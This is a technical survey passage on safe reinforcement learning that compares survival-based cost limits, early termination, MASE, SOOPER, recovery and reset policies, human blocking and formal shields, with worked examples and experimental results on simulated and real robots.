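Policies with equal survival probabilities can have very different average costs. Suppose each unit of cost halves the chance of survival, and two policies incur costs only at the first step. One always incurs a cost of 1, and the other incurs either 0 or 1,000 with equal chance. Both survive with a probability of almost exactly 0.5, but their average costs are 1 and 500.

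Milosevic and colleagues explain the gap with what they call a violation-depth profile. Up to a constant factor, it gives for each depth b the probability that the accumulated cost at the random moment T, written G_T, has reached b. The profile of the first policy is 1 up to a depth of 1 and 0 beyond it. That of the second policy is 0.5 all the way to 1,000. Average cost is the whole area under the profile, while survival counts shallow depths far more than deep ones:

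$$\mathbb{E}[G_T] = \int_0^\infty \Pr(G_T \ge b)\,db, \qquad 1 - \Pr(B_T = 1) = \int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda b}\,\Pr(G_T \ge b)\,db$$

λ sets how fast survival falls with cost, and at λ = 0.69 survival halves with each unit of cost. Half of the weight in the second integral then lies between depths 0 and 1, and only a thousandth lies beyond 10, so deepening a violation already past 10 adds almost no penalty for the agent.

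Survival does limit how often the cost gets high. The paper proves that

$$\Pr(G_T \ge b) \le \frac{1 - \Pr(B_T = 1)}{1 - e^{-\lambda b}}$$

With halving and a survival probability of 0.99, the chance that the cost has reached 1 is at most 2%. This bound is suitable when all serious violations are about equally bad, but not when an operator has to pay for the damage, because it does not limit how far the cost can exceed 1.

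Survival probability determines average cost in one special case, when the probability of reaching depth b is e^(−b/τ). The average cost is then τ and the survival probability is 1/(1 + λτ), so an average-cost limit of 1 is equivalent to requiring a survival probability of at least 0.59.

### Tests on simulated robots and muscles

Milosevic and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. They converted the limit into a per-step threshold of 25 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.25 and trained each method five times for a million steps. The table gives the return and, after the slash, the cost.

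| Task | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 829 / 1.3 | 2,779 / 0.4 | 1,522 / 20.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,021 / 1.6 | 2,608 / 0.2 | 1,163 / 18.2 |
| Humanoid | 2,683 / 0.3 | 5,549 / 0.0 | 881 / 7.2 |
| Hopper | 1,293 / 0.2 | 681 / 3.5 | 1,115 / 18.8 |
| RacecarCircle | 1.0 / 7.3 | 26.6 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 21.5 |
| PointPush | 1.8 / 13.4 | −0.3 / 80.7 | 0.4 / 18.3 |
| PointGoal | 15.6 / 59.6 | 25.6 / 57.6 | 8.2 / 32.8 |
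| CarButton | 15.5 / 303 | 0.1 / 311 | −0.8 / 41.0 |

The first four are running tasks with a speed limit, and both new algorithms stayed far below the cost limit on them. AS-SAC got much higher returns than CPO on three of the four. Part of that advantage comes from faster learning, since both new algorithms reuse old experience and CPO does not. The paper also lists the best published results after ten million steps, which have higher returns on all four tasks and stay within the cost limit.

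The navigation tasks are harder for graded stopping. On CarButton, both algorithms exceeded the limit more than tenfold. After three million steps, AS-SAC met the limit on both PointGoal and CarButton, but its return on CarButton was −1.6.

Varying λ on CarButton shows the difficulty more clearly. With λ fixed at 0.005, AS-SAC had a return of 11.3 and a cost of 232. At 0.1, both were zero, and no other setting tested gave a useful return within the limit. The puddle robot also switches from the short route to the long one without ever taking the middle route. The cause may be the same, but the experiment does not establish this.

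The profiles offer another explanation. Milosevic and colleagues measured them on policies trained without constraints and fitted an exponential curve to each. The curve starts at a probability of 1 in the special case above, about 0.8 for Ant and HalfCheetah, about 0.6 for the hopper, and about 0.2 for CarButton. The low value for CarButton suggests that a minority of runs incur large costs while most incur none, much like the policy that costs 0 or 1,000. The hopper is listed as a match in the paper's table but described as a mismatch in its text.

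However, a poor match only weakly predicts failure. VT-MPO also met the limit on Humanoid, RacecarCircle and PointPush, where the profiles did not match. MPO without any constraint met the limit on Humanoid and RacecarCircle too.

The researchers designed the framework mainly for limits that are not budgets. They trained simulated humans with 18, 22 and 90 muscles to walk with as little effort as possible, within limits on speed, joint torque, the number of active muscles and the force on the ground. The reward was 1 minus effort, and the constant 1 acted as a survival bonus, so they set η to zero. To check whether this bonus was enough on the 22-muscle model, they trained a second set of agents for survival alone. These agents had a survival probability of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary agents, so the effort term had not reduced survival.

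VT-MPO produced gaits about as human-like as those of a specialised method that keeps adjusting the weight of effort in its reward. On the 90-muscle model, the share of the gait that matched human data peaked at 62.9% for VT-MPO and 64.6% for the specialised method, and VT-MPO trained more steadily. VT-MPO reached its peak after 21 million steps and the specialised method after 90 million, but the researchers caution against reading this as a measure of learning speed. They had also tuned VT-MPO's limits beforehand to best match human gaits, so the method still required a search for good settings.

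### Tasks with distinct phases

CaT's normalisation causes problems when a task has phases that violate the same constraint by different amounts. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) described this problem for a simulated spacecraft that approaches a piece of tumbling debris, grips it between two arms and stops its rotation.

The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while it grips the debris. During the approach it has to move at about 0.1 metres per second, which is 0.09 over that limit, so c_i^max settles near 0.09. A drift that is 0.01 over the limit during the grip is then only 0.01/0.09 = 0.11 of the largest violation. With a ceiling of 0.25, δ is about 0.03, which is too small to discourage drift that could lose the debris.

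The researchers split the constraint in two. A loose limit of 0.08 applies throughout, and a tight limit of 0.01 applies only while the arms touch the debris. The tight limit has its own c_i^max, which the approach phase no longer inflates, so the same drift counts as nearly 1. They also raised the tight limit's ceiling to 0.5, which brings δ to about 0.5. The split increases δ roughly ninefold, and the higher ceiling doubles it.

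They treated the debris's own rotation in the same way. The spacecraft can't change this rotation before it grips the debris, so a limit that applied from the start would cut reward at every step. At δ = 0.25, only 0.3% of the reward would remain after 20 steps (0.4 seconds). The hard stop caused a similar failure on the quadruped.

The policy trained with the split constraints succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. A comparison policy was trained with a single constraint that switched from the loose to the tight limit at contact but kept one c_i^max for both phases. It approached and gripped the debris every time but succeeded in only 23.8% of trials. Its failures came at the end, when the spacecraft and the debris have to come almost to rest.

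Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues think this confirms their explanation, but the drop is larger than expected from the arithmetic alone. Moving at 0.1 exceeds the loose limit by only 0.02, so a drift of 0.01 over the tight limit should still count about half as much. Some of the 4,096 spacecraft simulated in parallel may have approached much faster while exploring, which would have inflated c_i^max further. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so chance may also have contributed.

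### Violations during training

All of these methods let the agent violate its constraints during training. The soft ceilings allow this because the agent has to spend time over a limit to learn how to get back under it. Stępień and colleagues started with a ceiling of zero so that their robots could first learn to move, and raised it only towards the end. Until then, the force limit had no effect. Even a hard constraint reduces the agent's reward only after the robot's knee has hit the ground.

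*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2025) describes constrained reinforcement learning as imposing constraints that a policy must satisfy during both training and execution. The paper uses CaT to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, but CaT does not ensure that the policy satisfies its constraints during or after training. Someone has to measure how often the trained policy violates them. The debris policy, for example, exceeded its contact force limit in 0.27% of steps.

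Chane-Sane and colleagues trained their rough-terrain policies on 4,096 simulated robots for ten hours, equivalent to about 15 months of walking for one robot. A real Solo-12 trained this way would regularly exceed its joint and foot limits at first, and would probably break long before it learned to stay within them. Milosevic and colleagues point out that a low continuation probability discourages an action but does not prohibit it. Where an unsafe action must never happen, they recommend adding a method that can rule it out, or using such a method instead.

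## Stopping or changing controller before a violation happens

All the stops described so far, hard or graded, respond to a violation that has already happened. To act earlier, a training system has to predict the violation and have a safe alternative. It can end the episode or hand control to another policy or a person. The methods differ mainly in how they allow for wrong predictions and in what they need before training starts.

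### Ending the episode when the predicted risk is too high

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to estimate the probability that an action in a given state will lead to an unsafe state, and they end the episode when this probability exceeds a threshold η. The classifier learns to distinguish steps in episodes that ended in an unsafe state from steps drawn at random from all episodes. It uses random steps because nobody can be sure that a particular step never leads to harm, so there are no examples that can be labelled safe.

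The threshold η determines how far the agent gets before the episode is stopped. Suppose an episode would end in a violation after H steps, and the predicted risk rises linearly from p₀ at the start to 1 at the violation. The episode then stops after about H(η − p₀)/(1 − p₀) steps. With H = 100 and p₀ = 0.1, it stops after about 44 steps for η = 0.5 and 78 steps for η = 0.8. A higher threshold lets the agent explore more of the task but leaves a smaller margin for prediction errors. The classifier also needs some violations to learn from, so this method reduces their number but cannot prevent the first ones.

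### How MASE decides when to stop

Wachi and colleagues designed MASE, their 2023 algorithm, to prevent the first violation as well. It works with a separate cost limit b for each step, which can come from the remaining tolerance. A model of the cost supplies an estimate μ(s, a) and an error margin Γ(s, a). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost of every action in every state lies within μ ± Γ. Training then proceeds as follows:

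1. For each action, compute the upper bound μ + Γ, capped at 1, the highest possible cost of a step.
2. Allow only the actions whose upper bound is at most b, and let the policy choose among them.
3. If the next state offers no allowed action, make an emergency stop there and return the agent to the start.
4. Replace the reward for the step that led to this state with a penalty.

Suppose the cost is the depth of the water on the puddle robot's next square, and the limit for this step is 0.5.

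| Move | Estimate μ | Error margin Γ | Upper bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Ahead | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | No |

The square ahead is probably shallow enough, but the robot has to avoid it until more data narrows the error margin. If the left-hand square were deep too, the robot would stop without entering any of them.

Early in training the error margins are wide, so many stops are false alarms. MASE therefore makes the penalty smaller when the uncertainty is greater:

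$$\hat r(s_h, a_h) = -\,\frac{c}{\min_a \Gamma(s_{h+1}, a)}$$

With c = 1, the penalty is −2 if the smallest error margin in the next state is 0.5, and −20 if it is 0.05. Each time the cost model improves, the program recalculates the penalties in its stored experience, so old false alarms don't keep distorting what the agent learns.

### What the guarantee assumes

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, MASE keeps every step within its limit during and after training. If the error margins are correct, no allowed action can exceed its limit. If no action is allowed, the agent stops before it incurs any cost.

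The second half of this argument requires a stop that works from every state, always returns the agent to the start and does no harm itself. Cutting the puddle robot's motors nearly meets these conditions, but cutting a car's engine on a motorway does not, and a drone falls if its rotors stop. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that such a stop amounts to halting time in any state. Wachi and colleagues themselves list this requirement as a major limitation, because a person may have to fetch and reset the machine each time.

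The first half depends on the error margins. One version of MASE gets them from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The proof for this version assumes that the cost function is sufficiently smooth and that measurement noise has a known bound. The Safety Gym tests used a deep Gaussian process, which handles many input variables better but lacks the same proof.

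A second theorem gives conditions under which the stops leave the best policy unchanged. The best policy must stay below every limit by some gap ζ, and the error margins Γ must be at most ζ/2. The upper bound then exceeds the true cost by at most 2Γ, which is no more than ζ, so MASE allows every action the best policy takes. The stop penalty must also outweigh any reward the agent could have collected. For rewards of up to 1 per step, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the theorem requires a penalty above 2.3 million, because discounting makes it grow exponentially with episode length. The listed stop penalty for the Safety Gym experiments is −1, so the theorem does not cover them.

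### What the MASE experiments tested

Wachi and colleagues ran MASE on two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, where each unsafe step counted as 1 against a tolerance of 20. They fixed the hazards' positions so that a safe solution existed, and trained each method five times. MASE stayed within the tolerance in every training episode. TRPO, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO exceeded it repeatedly, and Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes. MASE also needed less experience than Sauté RL to reach a good policy, but it ended with a lower reward than the other methods.

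Frequent emergency stops help explain the lower reward. MASE stopped 154 of 500 episodes on PointGoal1, including 24 of the last 100, and 397 of 500 on CarGoal1, including 46 of the last 100. The researchers attribute this to overly wide error margins, which keep the agent from exploring. The small penalty may also have given the agent little reason to avoid being stopped.

The absence of violations is not strong evidence for the predictions. A step costs at most 1, so MASE allows every action as long as at least 1 unit of tolerance remains. A simpler rule, ending the episode as soon as less than 1 unit remains, would also have kept every episode within the tolerance, without any model of the cost. In these tasks, the model only helps the agent continue after that point. The results for the early-terminated MDP are consistent with this. Its average reward and cost developed much as MASE's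 did, but it exceeded the tolerance in almost every episode because it stopped one unsafe step too late.

Wachi and colleagues tested the predictions more directly in a grid world where each step had its own limit. On 100 random 20-by-20 grids, they compared MASE with SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm designed for limits that never change. With a fixed limit, both avoided all violations and earned the same reward. With a varying limit, SNO-MDP broke it in 87 cases, while MASE never did and earned 2.4 times as much reward. This supports MASE's ability to handle varying limits, but the experiment didn't compare it with another algorithm designed for them.

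### Switching to a fallback policy

A machine that cannot stop safely needs a fallback policy, which takes over when the learning policy becomes too risky. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, uses a cautious policy trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data as its fallback. It also learns a model of how the machine moves and estimates how uncertain that model is.

Before each action, the program adds the cost already incurred to a prediction of the cost still to come:

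$$\Phi_t = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, \hat{Q}_c(s_t, a_t)$$

Here Q̂_c is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action now and following the fallback policy afterwards. It includes a penalty for every step at which the model's predictions are uncertain. If Φ is below the tolerance, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

Suppose the tolerance is 25 and there is no discounting. The agent has incurred a cost of 15, the predicted cost of the action and the fallback is 6, and the surcharge is 3. The total is 24, so the learning policy keeps control. If the next step adds a cost of 2 and the prediction stays the same, the total rises to 26 and the fallback takes over. Because the program predicts what would happen after a handover, the agent can go to places that the fallback policy would avoid, provided the fallback can still get it out without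 the total exceeding the tolerance.

The learning policy trains mostly on simulated episodes generated by the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the fallback policy would take over on the real machine. The terminal reward is a conservative estimate of the reward the fallback policy would collect from that point on, so the designer does not have to tune r_e.

In the puddle room, suppose the robot follows the short route and enters the first puddle at step 3. Its next move would take it into the second, so the fallback takes over and goes round, reaching the goal in seven more steps. The robot earns −7 + 20 = 13 after the handover, for an episode total of 10. With 13 as the terminal reward, the learner correctly values this episode at 10 and prefers the middle route, at 11. If no route were worth more than 10, the learner would have no reason to avoid the handover. With a terminal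 reward of −10, it would value the same episode at −13 and prefer any route worth more than that, even though the handover is harmless.

The simulated reward also includes a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because data from those states is needed to widen the range of policies known to be safe.

### The guarantee for SOOPER and its tests

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy used in every training episode has an expected discounted cost within the tolerance. This limits an average, so a single episode can still exceed the tolerance. They leave for future work limits that must hold with high probability in particular states. They assume smooth dynamics, normally distributed disturbances, correct uncertainty estimates, and a fallback policy that meets the tolerance under every model consistent with the designer's initial knowledge.

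A second theorem shows that, under these assumptions and if the dynamics are regular enough, regret relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average loss of return per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. This limits how long the agent can perform badly while it explores, which a guarantee about only the final policy would not do.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the fallback policies on one version of each of five simulated tasks and continued learning on a version with different physics. They ran each method five times and averaged costs over 128 episodes. SOOPER kept the average cost within the tolerance throughout training on all five tasks, and its returns matched or beat those of the other methods that did so. SOOPER still stayed within the limits when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to the actions,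 which were on a scale from −1 to 1.

They also trained a real remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the fallback policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. They repeated the experiment with a fallback policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while staying within its limit. These tests are strong evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator, although they cover only one car and one short task.

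When simulated episodes continued past the handover, the learner received no signal that it was relying on the fallback, and it kept incurring high costs on the race car and a pole-balancing cart task. Another test reduced the goal radius in PointGoal1 from 0.3 to 0.15. Two agents that learned from scratch failed within 200 episodes. A third agent started from the earlier policy, with emergency braking as its only fallback. It stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. A fallback policy that can already do part of the task therefore helps with learning as well as safety.

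### Learning how to get back

Designers who don't have a fallback policy can train one alongside the task policy. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy that earns reward for returning to states like the starting ones. Before each forward action, the program checks the value the reset policy assigns to it. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value is the estimated probability of getting back. When it falls below a threshold, the reset policy takes over at once (an "early abort"). A person has to step in only if the reset policy fails several times in a row.

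The reset policy's estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the program trains several estimators and compares their results. Suppose three of them estimate the probability of getting back as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.4. A pessimistic rule aborts because one estimate is below the threshold, while an optimistic rule lets the agent continue because it aborts only if all of them are.

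In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the agent reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated two-legged runner near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, because it wasted less time stuck at the bottom.

These reductions don't make training safe. The reset policy starts untrained, so it learns where the cliff is partly from falls. The ability to return is also an imperfect test of safety, because a robot can knock someone over and still return to the start.

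*Recovery RL* (2020) uses recorded data to learn where violations are likely before the task begins. A task policy then pursues only the reward, and a recovery policy takes control when a violation becomes likely. In six simulated settings, the method's trade-off between task successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of five earlier methods, and it was 3 times better on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The recorded data must contain information about violations, so it has to be collected where violations are acceptable.

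### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person can recognise many dangers that no one has written into a cost function. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play three Atari games for four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

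"Trial without Error" tested human oversight in three Atari games. A person first blocked catastrophic actions, and a classifier called the Blocker was then trained to imitate those decisions. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. No catastrophes occurred in either game with oversight, while an agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, but the agent still found situations in which the Blocker failed. As the agent learns, it reaches states that the person never saw, so the Blocker can become unreliable even if it performed well on the original data.

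A comparison agent received the penalties but had no actions blocked after the initial phase, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the agent forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes after a long period without any, so that it had to repeat them. This supports keeping the Blocker in place permanently. In Pong, the Blocker also worked with other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

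Human labour is the main obstacle. If a person could judge ten steps a second, watching 100 million steps would take about 2,800 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Training a Blocker reduces the time a person must spend watching, but the Blocker needs enough examples of danger to learn from. If a dangerous situation comes up once an hour, collecting 1,000 examples takes 1,000 hours. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would need years of human time for other Atari games. They also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, and slowed the games down so that the person could react, neither of which is possible when a car is already sliding on ice.

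Later systems are designed to automate more of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent alongside the learning policy to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to give control back. A person remains available as a last resort.

### How interventions bias learning

After every handover, the designer has to decide which action to record in the training data. Suppose the puddle robot tries to drive into a puddle, but a supervisor steers it around and it reaches the goal. If the log pairs the robot's intended move with the good result, the robot may learn that driving towards puddles leads to the goal, which is true only while the supervisor is there.

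Some algorithms can use such data consistently by treating the supervisor as part of the environment. *Recovery RL* does this with stored experience. But PPO and similar algorithms assume that the current policy chose every action in the data, and *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows that recovery actions therefore bias the update. The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the learning policy to its probability under the policy that chose it. This ratio is undefined when the recovery policy always takes the same action in a given state, because such a policy has no probability density.

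Their solution is to leave the recovery steps out of the policy update but keep their consequences in the return. Write θ for the policy's adjustable parameters, R for the region in which the learning policy has control, and G for the return of the whole episode, including any recovery. The correct direction for the update is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_{t:\, s_t \in R} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

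The formula works because the probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of its steps. The recovery policy does not depend on θ, so the factors for recovery steps drop out of the derivative. The learner still gets credit or blame for the steps that led to the handover.

This gradient improves the combined performance of the learning and recovery policies, which can differ from the learning policy's performance alone. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference in return by 2r_max β/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward per step and β is the discounted share of time that the learning policy would spend outside R on its own. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if β is below 1%.

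When a predictable recovery policy takes over, SafeExplorer also calculates the value of that state from what actually follows. For example, if a recovery succeeds after 20 steps, the value is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 times that of the state where the learner regains control. The learner also imitates recovery actions, but only those from successful recoveries.

### What SafeExplorer saved

The researchers tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane), the four-legged Ant, and a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1. A recovery policy took over when the body strayed too far from an upright pose, and the permitted distance grew during training. The table gives the average number of falls over ten training runs. The last row adds the falls from training the recovery policy.

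| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, with recovery training | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

SafeExplorer fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often than PPO and earned at least as much reward. Including falls during the recovery policy's own training reduces these factors to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. With those falls included, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fell far less often than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, but they also earned less reward. On Ant, SafeExplorer earned 2,698, compared with 1,153 for CPO and 1,530 for PPO-Lagrangian. The larger factors are relevant if a recovery policy already exists, if many training runs share it, or if it can learn in a simulator.

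The experiments support the full method more than they support the corrected gradient alone. A version that treated recovery steps as the learner's own earned similar or higher reward on HalfCheetah and Go1, but fell between 3.4 and 11 times as often as SafeExplorer across the three robots. Correcting the gradient without the other changes gave the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah. On Ant, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, imitating only the successful recoveries made the largest difference, raising the reward by about 2,500.

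Daneshmand and colleagues intend the recovery policy to stay in place after training. When they switched it off, the trained Ant still earned a high reward but sometimes fell. On Go1, the recovery policy still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training. All the tests were in simulation, and the eight million steps used for Ant would take about 111 hours on a real robot.

### What has to exist before training

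| Method | Needed beforehand | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | A way to end an episode safely | The classifier needs early violations |
| Emergency stop (MASE) | A safe stop from every state and reliable error margins for the cost | The stop does harm, or the margins are too narrow |
| Fallback policy (SOOPER) | A safe policy and a well-calibrated model, which training improves | Single episodes can exceed an average limit |
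| Learned reset | A start to return to and a person for manual resets | The reset policy is untrained at first |
| Recovery policy | Recorded violations or a separately trained controller | Recovery starts too late or does not work |
| Human blocking | An attentive person and a task slow enough to interrupt | The person tires, or the trained Blocker meets unfamiliar states |

An emergency stop is the simplest choice for a slow robot with someone nearby to reset it. A machine that has to keep moving needs a fallback or recovery policy instead, and a weak one can be worse than none. On a simulated two-legged walker, Daneshmand and colleagues found that weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO without a recovery policy, and the walker failed to learn its task. They recommend testing a recovery policy before using it, by starting it in the off-balance states where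 it would have to take over and counting how often it prevents a fall. In the walker tests, this count predicted how well a recovery policy would work during the walker's training, but the reward the policy had earned in its own training did not.

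## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and removes or replaces unsafe ones. It changes only the current action, whereas a recovery policy takes control for many steps. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves whether a system obeys a written rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied it to agents that are still learning. Before training, they compute the shield from the rule and a rough model of the environment, so it works from the agent's first step.

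### Turning a rule into a shield

The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example, □¬COLLIDE, which means that no collision occurs at any step. A rule can also cover a sequence of events. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With G for "always", X for "one second later" and ∧ for "and", the part of the rule about closing the valve is

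$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

In words, whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for two more seconds. A program then builds the shield as follows:

1. It converts the rule into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of whatever the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open.
2. It adds an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model that the designer supplies. The abstraction lists what could happen next but not how likely it is. Here, the inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1.
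3. It combines the two into a game. The controller picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows.
4. It deletes every game state that breaks the rule. It then deletes every state from which the environment can force the controller into a deleted one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states are the winning region, from which the controller can always keep to the rule.
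5. In each state, it allows only the actions that stay in the winning region whatever the environment does.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would fill the tank to its limit. Below 4 litres, the shield keeps the valve open, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

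Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule in any environment that fits the abstraction. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in at least one such environment.

In the puddle room with a tolerance of 1, the shield has to track the remaining tolerance z as well as the robot's square. Once the robot has entered one puddle, z is 0 and the shield blocks every move into another. It must also block some moves onto dry floor. Suppose the first puddle borders a dry square surrounded by puddles. A robot that reached that square through the first puddle would have z = 0 and would enter water again on its next move, so the shield must block the move onto it. The robot can go back the way it came instead. If the edge of the first puddle is too steep to climb, the robot has no safe way out, so the shield must also block the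 move into the first puddle, even though the tolerance would allow it.

On the short route, the robot can leave the first puddle safely, so the shield lets it enter that puddle and blocks only the second. The robot then goes around it and earns a return of 10, the same as with SOOPER's fallback policy. Unlike a robot that the supervisor stops at its second puddle, this robot stays within its tolerance and can explore the rest of the room.

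### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. Preemptive shields need a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. Post-posed shields work with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and a post-posed shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

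With either type, the agent should observe the shield's state, such as the remaining tolerance, just as it should when a stop depends on the running cost. If it does, and the rule for choosing replacement actions stays fixed, the shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process. Learning algorithms that are guaranteed to converge on such processes are therefore still guaranteed to converge with the shield in place.

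Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents on five tasks:

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | The shielded agent reached the top score; an unshielded one with large penalties did not |
| 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path |
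| Simulated car on a 480-by-480-pixel course | No crashes | 2 s | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | Not given | No violations, and about the same score as without a shield |
| Water tank | As above | Under 1 s | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

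These results show that a shield can prevent violations without slowing learning, and often speeds it up. They are weaker evidence of how shields would perform on real machines, because these shields had unusually good information. The abstractions of both grids were exact. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield got its inputs directly from the simulator.

### Recording the proposed or the executed action

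A post-posed shield raises the same question as a handover: which action should the training program record? Suppose the puddle robot is in the first puddle and tries to drive ahead into the second. The shield sends it round instead, and the rest of the episode brings it 13. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record this:

| What the program records | What the robot learns |
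|---|---|
| Proposed action | Driving ahead is worth 13, the same as going round |
| Proposed action with a penalty of, say, 1 | Driving ahead is worth 12 |
| Executed action | Going round is worth 13; nothing about driving ahead |
| Both, with the penalty on the proposed action | Driving ahead is worth 12 and going round 13 |

With the first option, the robot has no reason to stop proposing to drive into the puddle, so it depends on the shield. With the third option, the robot learns only from moves it actually made, but its estimate for driving ahead doesn't change. The third option also biases the updates of PPO and similar algorithms, as recovery actions do.

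Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated drone that had to hover in place, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. They tested replacement, which substitutes a random safe action, and projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. With both, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections, and on average did better than the unshielded agents. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because a random safe action is often one the policy would rarely choose. They recommend the penalty where possible, and recording executed actions only for algorithms that can learn from another policy's experience.

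In Alshiekh and colleagues' 15-by-9 grid, however, agents with penalties settled on a worse path. In principle, such a penalty should not change the best path, since the agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself, so the difference probably comes from how the agents explored. Whether a penalty helps has to be tested on each task.

How the shield corrects unsafe actions also affects exploration. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries actions there far more often than others. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions at the next step, and almost none after several unsafe proposals in a row. Random replacement spreads the corrected actions over the whole safe set. All the methods prevented violations, but random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or what the researchers call masking,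 which offers the agent only safe actions. They tested only the drone and a pendulum, so the ranking may not hold for more complex machines.

### Shields that allow some risk

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues ignore probabilities, so they treat an unlikely slide like a likely one. They would block the puddle robot's seven-step route, on which it slides through two puddles in one episode out of a hundred. A probabilistic shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

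$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

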